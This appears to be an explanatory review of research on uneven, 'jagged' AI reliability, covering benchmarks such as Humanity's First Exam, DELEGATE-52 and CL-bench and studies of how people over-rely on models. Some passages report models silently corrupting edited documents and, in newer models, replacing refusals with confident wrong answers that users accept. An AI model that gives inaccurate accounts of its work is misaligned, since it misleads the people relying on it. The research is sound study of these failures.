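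The prompts form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The models could not search the web or run code. A model got credit for a family only if it answered all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

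The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but on average they earned credit for only 85.8% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra earned credit for the most families, 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models 18.6%.

Kelly and colleagues also report the gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Even weak models solved nearly every family at least once, so this gap is roughly 100% minus the every-time score and adds little new information.

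### Whether the errors are random

GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have produced 16 correct answers in a row for about 70% of the families. It did so for 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families.

In an extreme case, a model would always miss the same 11 prompts and always answer the other 533 correctly. Its single-try score would be 98%. If the 11 prompts belonged to different families, it would fail 11 of the 136 families and score 92% by family, which is close to Astra's result. Astra failed the equivalent of about ten families and was consistent on the rest.

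The difference matters because asking again corrects a random slip but not a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a test of visual understanding, includes several of these repeated mistakes. In one question, the models had to judge from a photograph whether two more white books would fit on a long library shelf with gaps in it. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all wrongly answered on each of three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian displays these questions because the models failed them, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

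Reliability seems to have improved less in agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. According to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, agents' accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately in highly structured settings and barely in open-ended tasks. Because an agent must get many steps right to complete one task, small error rates compound. If a task takes 16 steps, each step works 98% of the time and no later step repairs a mistake, the agent will complete about 72% of its tasks.

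### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues collected social media posts about simple mistakes by leading models, then wrote new questions that each tested a single skill. In May and June 2026, they tried the questions on five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four tries. A question also had to be simple and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

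The exam is therefore not a fair sample of easy questions, and models would presumably do better on a fair one. The share of families Astra lost, 7.6%, is not an estimate of how often it fails everyday requests.

However, the filter could let through questions that models rarely miss. Five models tried each question four times, which gave 20 chances for a mistake. If each model answered a question correctly 98% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake was still 33%, and one mistake was enough for the question to pass the filter. Some of the questions may be of this kind, which would help explain how newer models score 96% to 98% on a test built from failures. The filter can also hide weaknesses, since it removed any question that all five older models answered correctly, even if a newer model would miss it.

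The researchers also selected questions that people tended to answer correctly. Faisal reports that at least three of four people correctly answered each seed question in the final set, and that these people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. That is below the best models' 96% to 98%, although the two figures may not cover the same prompts. The exam is therefore weak evidence that people would do better overall, but much better evidence about where the models still fail.

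### Images and symbols

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In Faisal's breakdown, 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths, and another 23% from miscounting objects. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text and symbols. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model can spell out a word before reversing it, but if it has misread which way an arrow points, a longer chain of reasoning starts from the same mistake.

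The exam category closest to GPT-3's letter puzzles is algorithmic and symbolic execution, in which the model has to manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning. It has 8 families and 32 prompts, or 6% of the exam. Another 52 prompts test whether a model obeys formatting rules or prohibitions that go against what it would naturally write.

The overall figures allow a rough estimate of how well Astra, the best model, handles symbols. Its 2.2% error rate means it missed about 12 of the 544 prompts. If the share of visual errors was the same for Astra as for all 18 models combined, only about three of the 12 were not visual. Even if all three were on the 32 symbol prompts, Astra would have gotten 91% of those right. Astra's errors may be divided differently, but this estimate is far above GPT-3's near-zero score on reversed words.

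### Editing a document and undoing the edit

People who ask a model to edit a document usually want changes to the whole document and may not have time to check every line. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) simulated such work in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They tested 19 models from six companies on DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes.

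Each simulation starts with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, such as the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. The model first receives an instruction to transform the document, for example by splitting the ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, the model receives those files and an instruction to reverse the change by merging them into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so nobody has to write a correct answer for each edit.

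Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 interactions. The output of each step became the input of the next, so an early mistake could remain to the end. Each prompt also included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that weren't needed for the edit, as often happens when software gathers files automatically.

The researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each field to measure the damage. The recipe program splits each recipe into parts and bases 40% of the score on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kilograms or listing the ingredients in a different order does not lower it. Exact match would have penalized all three changes equally. A model that ignored both instructions would score 100%, so the researchers also checked that the models attempted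 the edits.

The table shows how closely the documents matched the originals, averaged over all the fields.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

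The top three models' final scores averaged about 75%, so the paper says they corrupt 25% of document content. That figure is the points lost on the researchers' scale, not the share of words that were wrong, since one wrong quantity can lower the score by many points.

A short test would have missed some of the differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip, but Kimi K2.5 was 16 points ahead by the end.

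### Rare but severe damage

If a model lost the same share of a document's content in every interaction, losing 25% over 20 interactions would mean losing about 1.4% each time, because 0.986^20 is about 0.75. At that rate, every edit might introduce a few small mistakes.

Laban and colleagues found a different pattern, in which critical failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. They defined a critical failure as a round trip that lowered the score by at least 10 points. In many other round trips, the models reproduced the documents almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one critical failure in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 did in 55%.

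The failures also seem to be concentrated in certain documents or edits, much like the errors in Humanity's First Exam. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of its first round trips. If the risk had been the same for every document and every round trip, 78% of its runs would have had a critical failure by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did.

Better models had critical failures later and in fewer interactions, but they did not make fewer small errors. Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the leading models did it mostly by making content incorrect. An error such as a wrong amount in a ledger is probably harder to notice than a missing page.

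### Fields, document length and tools

The models' performance depended heavily on the field. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. By that standard, 17 of the 19 models were ready for Python code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, was ready for only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better on code and on repetitive, highly structured documents such as chess records, and worse on recipes and fiction. A model's flawless editing of Python was therefore little evidence that it could be trusted with a company's earnings statement.

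Longer documents were damaged more. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. After the first round trip, the two scores had been only seven points apart. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

A program can change one line of a file and leave the rest alone, so the researchers tested whether tools would help. They gave four GPT models a simple system for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with it, by an average of six points. GPT-5.2 lost the least, falling from 66.1% to 63.4%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The models made about 8 to 12 tool calls per task and used two to five times as many input tokens. They often rewrote whole files instead of editing them with code.

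This result applies only to a basic set of tools, and Laban and colleagues say that a better system might help. They also excluded tasks that a short program could do by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The result is therefore consistent with the advice to use code for edits with an exact rule, such as reversing a string. It suggests that access to code is less useful when the edit also requires judgment, such as deciding which category each expense belongs to.

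The simulation is harsher than most real work in one respect, because nobody checks the document or restores an earlier version during the 20 interactions. Repeating and reversing edits is also an unusual way to work. The result after a single round trip may be more realistic for someone who checks the document each time, but GPT-5.4 still lost an average of 5.7 points over those two edits.

The scores also come from models released in early 2026 or before, so they are weak evidence about newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's models improved quickly during the period covered, from a final score of 14.7% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

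### Learning from material in the prompt

Dou and colleagues' CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from the material it receives, rather than preserve it as in editing. Experts wrote 500 sets of material, all either new or very obscure, and 1,899 tasks based on them. A model that saw the tasks without the material solved fewer than 1% of them, so recall from pretraining barely helped.

The tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements each. Another model checks each answer against them, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. Ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

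| Category | Example | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Judging a case under an invented legal system | 18% | 25% |
| Rule systems | Playing a new game by its rules | 17% | 24% |
| Procedures | Troubleshooting a product from its manual | 19% | 24% |
| Discovery and simulation | Finding a law in experimental data | 12% | 18% |

Scores varied more within categories than the averages suggest. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying written legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. In the same category, most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks based on a new mathematical system. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points higher on applying legal provisions than on giving legal advice, which required weighing evidence and deciding which principles were relevant.

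Dou and colleagues' breakdown of failed answers shows that misusing material in the prompt was at least as serious a problem as ignoring it, although they emphasize the latter. Misuse was more common in seven of the ten models. For GPT-5.1, 55% of the failed answers ignored something relevant, 62% misused something and 35% broke a formatting rule. An answer could do more than one of these.

One task combined several of these failures. The prompt contained the manual for a drone delivery system and a request to send hazardous material in gusting winds. The request called for bypassing the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

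More reasoning helped only modestly. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at its low reasoning setting and 23.7% at its high one. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% at its high setting.

These low scores alone don't show uneven ability. The material is long and unfamiliar, an expert needed about 20 hours to prepare each set, and many people would presumably fail the tasks too. The evidence of unevenness is the difference in scores between tasks, though some of that difference may reflect how hard the tasks are for anyone.

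### Chats, notes and bank statements

A second test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), replaces specialist documents with material from ordinary life. Its 405 tasks are based on group chats, scattered notes, revision histories, fitness logs and similar records. Ten models from early 2026 solved 13.8% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%. The average was 16.2% for conversations, 13.1% for records of activity and 12.0% for notes and revisions.

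Tracking personal progress over time was the hardest of the nine narrower categories. In one of these tasks, the model is given workout logs from before and after an injury and has to identify which muscles the injury affected most. GPT-5.4 solved 10.4% of the tasks in this category but 30.4% of those based on group conversations and meetings.

Depending on the model, 76% to 84% of failed answers in this test misused some of the material, while 35% to 45% ignored something relevant. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find the biggest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. It correctly identified convenience stores but got the monthly totals wrong and misclassified cash withdrawals. In a task about a work chat, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that Alice, who had created the channel and set its rules, was in charge. It treated Clara, who made the final decisions, as a subordinate.

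Long input does not explain most of these failures. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 did best on the longest material, solving 23.1% of the tasks with more than 32,000 tokens. The models were also inconsistent across repeated tries. On a subset of 50 tasks, the share a model solved every time fell steeply as the number of tries increased, and the share it solved at least once rose little after eight tries.

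### Answers that miss only a few requirements

All-or-nothing scoring makes these results look worse than a more lenient scale would. GPT-5.4's score on CL-bench Life rises from 19% to about 77% if an answer has to meet only 60% of a task's requirements. Exact match similarly gives no credit for a word with one wrong letter.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect in CL-bench. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If it had met each requirement independently with a 76% chance, it would have completed a task with 16.6 requirements only about 1% of the time. Its failures were therefore concentrated in some answers, which missed many requirements, while others missed none.

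Zhong and colleagues' claim that most failures were near misses depends on how a near miss is defined. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement on 281 tasks, about a fifth of the tasks it failed. Three-quarters of those missed requirements concerned how the answer should behave, such as its format, its order or its handling of special cases.

In the paper's main example, a user asks a model to record anomalies in a stream of events. A rule elsewhere in the 40,000-token prompt requires the log to include the exact label "Sequence_Gap_Warning" if an event number is missing. A model that detects the missing number but describes it in other words fails the task, even though it interpreted the data correctly.

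The user's request alone revealed only 23% of the requirements of this kind, but the researchers traced 96% of them to the task or its material. None of the twelve existing methods tested, mostly for finding relevant passages or checking answers, improved GPT-5.1's score by more than one point. But its score rose to 28.1% when it first listed the rules that its answer had to follow, then wrote a draft, checked it against the list and repaired any violations. The same method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1% to 22.3%.

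When the researchers asked the model for such a list, its rules covered 94% of the requirements of this kind that the test would check. Yet even with the list, the model failed more than 70% of the tasks. Much of the remaining difficulty must lie in applying the rules or in other parts of the task.

### What has become of short edits

The leading models no longer fail almost completely at short text edits, the weakness that made GPT-3 a standard example. The most direct evidence is NC-Bench's text-editing test, where the top scores are about 99%. The rough estimate for symbol tasks in Humanity's First Exam is consistent with those scores. In a single round trip on DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.2 did better on local text edits than on edits that reorganized a whole document.

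These results don't show that short edits are completely reliable. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 99% of edits right will make at least one mistake in about 15% of batches of 16. Models also still fail at some simple text operations, as Wen and colleagues' 2026 test of copying long, repetitive strings showed.

The clearest remaining failures involve images, long documents and rules the user's request does not mention. Document editing gets harder well before the text is long by current standards. On documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly two pages), GPT-5.4 lost 2.7 points after one round trip and 8.6 after ten.

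## Studies of what people expect from a model and how they rely on it

Someone who has watched a model make several short edits without a mistake may well give it a whole ledger next. That would be sensible with a human assistant, because people's abilities tend to go together. Anyone who can solve calculus problems has almost certainly learned arithmetic, so a person's success on one hard question is good evidence that they can answer many easier ones. Pretraining doesn't move in order from easy material to hard, and a model's success on a hard question is weaker evidence about the easy ones. Users who knew which tasks a model fails at could avoid them, so much of the harm from unevenness comes from wrong guesses about where it will fail.

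People seem to make this inference about machines as well as humans. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants judged themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also tended to overestimate how well the agents would do compared with themselves.

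### How one answer changes beliefs about the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how seeing a model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. Respondents in an online survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks, 57 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and 22 from a difficult subset of BIG-bench.

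Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To include fewer of these pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change a belief, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples, including 492 test pairs, each judged by at least eight people.

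The changes were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT identified the one that did 81% of the time. A simple formula based only on whether the first answer was right was correct 60% of the time. GPT-4, with ten solved examples in its prompt, was correct 64% of the time, so it predicted poorly what people would conclude from a model's answers.

Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones. For random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a changed belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People hardly change their view of a model's knowledge of chemistry when it correctly answers a basic question about color, but a wrong answer makes them doubt that knowledge. This is how one would judge a student, and it can make people too pessimistic about a model. Someone who saw GPT-3 fail to reverse "objects" might reasonably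 have concluded that it could not answer trivia questions either. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting program after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

### Why a more capable model can do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy in use depends on which questions people give it, so a more capable model can make more mistakes in practice. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable calculus. A user who understands A's limits gives it only arithmetic, and A gets everything right. A user who sees B solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of question in equal numbers, and B gets only two-thirds right.

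The researchers proved that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models in which one can answer everything the other can, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows only that some choice of questions would produce the reversal. To find out whether people's actual choices might, they scored eight models with this formula:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is BERT's estimate of the probability that people would give to a correct answer. The number α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. With α = 1, the formula represents someone who uses a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. With α = 99, the threshold is 99%. The researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The table shows four of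 the eight models.

| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models for the relaxed user and the worst for the strictest one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too much when mistakes have serious consequences.

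The evidence for this is weaker than the reversal in the table suggests. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would trust the answers that the model gets wrong. The scores imply that this trust is a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, with a difference of one or two points. A weak model can also score better without being more predictable, because it fails the first question more often, which lowers people's expectations in general. Finally, the formula doesn't simulate anyone handing over work, and a user who insisted on 99% would presumably have used neither model very much.

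In three cases, respondents who saw Llama 2 70B answer one question correctly became more confident that it would answer a second one correctly, but it got the second one wrong. It answered a question about consumer spending and then failed at a short sum. It worked out which position one soccer player ended up in but failed on an almost identical problem about her teammate. It knew what Hume thought morality was based on but could not tell which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong, a stabbing or a parent taking away a child's games.

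### Errors on easy questions, and errors that people miss

In ordinary use nobody grades a model's answers, so users have to notice the wrong ones themselves. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied where models fail and whether people notice. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series (GPT-3 to GPT-4), Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2, and the openly developed BLOOM family.

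The questions covered five areas. In a first study with human participants, the researchers looked for a measurable feature of each task that matched how hard people expected it to be, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carries in a sum. For science questions they used direct ratings. They then converted all these measures and ratings to a common scale, the percentage of people expected to fail.

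| Area | Example | Expected to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams | ngiotuq → quoting | 50% |
| Geography | The largest city less than 98 km from Altea | 93% |
| Science | What shining a light through a diamond can do | 37% |
| Text transformations | Shorten each keynote in an agenda by 15 minutes and move the rest forward | 55% |

Within each area, accuracy fell as the expected difficulty rose, so people's expectations helped predict which anagrams or sums a model would get wrong. But there was almost no difficulty level at which users could rely on the models to be right. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions. It was not clearly better on easy ones except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe how a user might see a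 model add 50-digit numbers, start using it as a calculator, and then find that it fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds at "3913 + 92 =".

The easiest questions in a set may still be hard. All three of the paper's example geography questions have an expected failure rate above 90%, so a model that misses the easiest questions in that area hasn't necessarily failed at something simple. The anagrams are better evidence of failure at simple tasks because they start at three letters ("efe" for "fee"), and the GPT models' mistakes on easy anagrams were among the clearest in the study.

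### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from cases in which the model avoided answering. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Wrong as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Newer model | 70 | 2 | 28 | 93% |

The newer model is more accurate, but it gives users nearly three times as many wrong answers. The real models changed in this direction. Later GPT-3 models avoided questions far less often than early ones, and GPT-4 almost never did. Wrong answers replaced much of this avoidance. The models were also not much more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones, though a cautious person would be.

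However, the researchers also counted text that wasn't an answer as avoidance, and the base models often produced such text, so some of the drop in avoidance was not a loss of caution. When the later models did avoid a question, they more often output some form of "I don't know", which is an improvement.

In a second study, participants judged whether models' outputs were correct. They accepted many wrong answers as right, including on questions that people recognize as hard. The rate of these mistakes was low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but to check which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea, a person more or less has to know the answer already. By the same reasoning, GPT-3's failures with reversed words were less dangerous than its wrong answers to trivia questions, because readers could tell that the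 reversed words were wrong.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the style and length of an explanation affect users' confidence, regardless of its quality.

Zhou and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models that use tools, and all the models they tested are now obsolete. The best current models get nearly every question in Humanity's First Exam right on a single try, so their errors are rarer but also harder to discover in advance. If a model gets 98% of easy questions right and its errors are random, someone who tries it on ten of them has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes. If its errors are concentrated in one topic, a trial on other topics will not reveal them.

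### The consultants and the origin of "jagged"

The best-known evidence on how people rely on an uneven model comes from a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The paper gave jagged performance its name by describing a jagged frontier between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it, even within one piece of work.

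In the experiment, researchers tested the starting ability of 758 consultants, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. One set of tasks, on developing and launching a new product, was within GPT-4's abilities. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half of the initial test improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

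The other task was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

| Group | Correct answers to the brand case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and the overview of prompting | 60% |

The two groups with GPT-4 scored about 19 points lower on average than the group without it. Because the groups were randomly assigned, we can estimate that among consultants who would have solved the case alone, at least 16% got it wrong with GPT-4, and at least 29% got it wrong with both GPT-4 and the overview. Harvard Business School attributes the failures to overreliance, since consultants tended to follow GPT-4's analysis to the wrong conclusion. The overview may have made them more willing to rely on GPT-4, although the scores alone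 can't show this.

The 19-point loss measures the damage when a model is wrong and persuasive, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose the brand case to produce such an error. In One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs*, co-author Ethan Mollick recalls that it was hard to find a task at which good consultants would reliably beat GPT-4. The team settled on one that exploited the model's blind spots, so it would give a wrong but convincing answer.

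*Organization Science* published the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in March 2026. Accounts of the gain in quality vary, with MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reporting an improvement in performance of up to 40%, but the reported loss is the same, at about 19 points. The study used GPT-4, an older model, and a current one might well solve the brand case. MIT Sloan defines the jagged frontier as changing over time, so a consultant who learned in 2023 which tasks to keep away from GPT-4 would have to learn again for its successors.

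### Reliance on better models and on easy tasks

People may still rely too much on a better model. One Useful Thing describes a separate experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who used high-quality AI became careless and less skilled at making their own judgments. A person who rarely catches a model in a mistake has less reason to keep checking. People may also not notice that their judgment has got worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites work from 2026 in which unreliable AI advice could make people three times less accurate but twice as confident.

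People often ask a model easy questions they could answer themselves, so its errors on those questions still matter. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares how often people expected to use AI for a task with how often they did. Almost nobody expected to use it to find another word for "enjoy" or to work out what day comes two days after Monday. Yet 54% of the participants given the first task used it, as did more than 21% for the second. Actual and predicted use differed significantly for 8 of the 12 easy tasks and 3 of the 12 difficult ones. The participants also overestimated how much AI would help them with simple tasks.

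### Where people and models find the same things hard

People's expectations would cause little trouble if models did worse on the questions people find hard, and sometimes they do. Besides Zhou and colleagues' results, the Dutch word-puzzle study found that models did better on puzzles that more people solved, but the French trivia study found topics on which models did no better on easy questions. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, reports that their accuracy followed human experts' ratings of each prediction's difficulty and feasibility. The models' own confidence ratings did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

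People and models can share the same odd failures. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), both correctly completed a scenario in which soup gets warmer but did badly when the soup is on the table and gets colder. Changing a single word in a question often raised or lowered accuracy for both. People's abilities are therefore somewhat uneven too, so an observer who infers one of a person's abilities from another will sometimes be wrong.

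Agreement was much weaker in a test close to GPT-3's letter puzzles. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 New York Times Spelling Bee puzzles. Solvers get seven letters and make as many words of four or more letters as they can. Every word must include one compulsory letter, and letters can repeat. If the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is compulsory, "wagon" counts but "along" does not. The newspaper's data show how many of 10,000 solvers found each word.

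The researchers tested five Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, each under several settings, for a total of 39 configurations. They compared the words' order of difficulty for people and models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation ranged from 0.28 for some Qwen3 models to 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. People and models tended to find the same words hard, but with many exceptions.

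| Word | People who found it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| toon | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| annotation | 86.1% | 96.6% |
| illicit | 84.3% | 98.3% |

The last column makes the models look worse than the strongest ones were, because 30 of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models. The best of those found only 23% of the words on average, against 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for GPT-5 mini. With this mix, even an average word must have had a miss rate of roughly two-thirds or more. But the stronger models also missed "data" most of the time. It appeared in five puzzles, which gave the 39 configurations 195 chances to find it, and they found it 12 times. Even if Claude and GPT-5 mini accounted for all 12, they missed the word in at least 33 of their 45 attempts.

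These were omissions, and no configuration used a forbidden letter in its final list. The human solvers also had an advantage, since the newspaper offers hints about the first letters and lengths of the remaining words, while the models were not told how many words to look for.

Tuck and Verma suggest that models overlook words with unusual letter patterns, such as the repeated letters in "papa", but they did not test this. The Qwen3 models may also have missed words because the researchers ran them with a setting that discourages reusing tokens. The way words divide into tokens doesn't seem to explain which words these models missed, because a word's number of tokens didn't help predict this once the researchers accounted for its length in letters.

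The most negative result on shared difficulty comes from grading. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from eight studies in which models graded schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten questions. The models ranged from BERT and its relatives to Llama, Mistral, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more heavily. It is 1 when two graders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

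Questions on which human graders agreed closely were no easier for the models. For example, one question asked pupils to name one trait of a character called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human graders agreed with each other more on this question than on any of the other nine (0.968), but it was the hardest for the models. The best model reached 0.734 and GPT-4 reached 0.495. In Hardy's own trials, models often accepted "helping" or "frustrated" as a trait, although "helping" is an action and "frustrated" is a passing mood. More detailed instructions hardly changed this. Hardy also cites earlier work in which adding graded examples to the prompt did not improve any GPT model and made many worse.

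The analysis covers only ten questions, so it can't show that human and model difficulty are unrelated. Its estimate of the link is almost exactly zero, but the margin of uncertainty includes a moderate positive or negative link. Agreement between graders is also an unusual measure of difficulty, because it depends on how clear the grading rules are as well as how hard they are to apply. The Rose question is still a clear counterexample for a school that plans to give a model whatever its teachers find simplest to grade. Hardy advises using agreement between human graders to check the quality of the grades, not to predict how well a model will do.

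## Ways to predict where a model will fail

A task's difficulty for people is at best a rough guide to where a model will fail. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) notes that people can find it hard to predict what a model can't do, while machine-learning systems have become notably better at predicting when other such systems will succeed. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a job can use one of these predictors, ask the model how hard the job is, test the model on the job, or check each result.

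### Scores from other tasks and models

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) tried to predict missing results in BIG-bench. They collected 56,143 scores, each for one model on one task with zero to five examples in the prompt. They hid some scores and trained a small neural network to predict them from the model's family and size, the task and the number of examples. The network's typical error was under 5 percentage points, and its predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in scores.

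That test was fairly easy because the researchers hid scores at random. The network might have to predict a model's score with two examples after seeing its scores on the same task with one and three. In the hardest version, they hid all of one model family's scores on a group of tasks. The share of the variation in scores that the network explained fell to 86%. If the scores were equally spread out in both tests, the typical error rose from about 5 points to about 8.

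Even in the hardest version, the network had other families' scores on the hidden tasks, so it could learn which tasks were hard for models in general. Much of the 86% may come from this rather than from information about the new family's particular weaknesses. The method also can't predict scores on a task that no model has tried, because it represents each task only as a label.

The study is weakest on tasks where models fail completely, which matter most here. Ye and colleagues left out tasks on which every model scored zero, and when the network's predictions were wrong, they were often too high. In several cases, the network predicted a sudden improvement in larger models that did not happen.

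The results are more useful for deciding what to test first. Eight well-chosen tasks predicted a new model family's scores on other tasks as accurately as did BIG-bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks. Sixteen randomly chosen tasks were equally accurate. The tasks in the best small sets differed from one another. A tester with little time will therefore learn more about a model's range from varied tasks than from hard ones.

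### Rating what each question demands

A model's average score on a test doesn't show which questions it is likely to fail. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but predicting from that score alone would give it the same 79.8% chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) therefore rate each question separately in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

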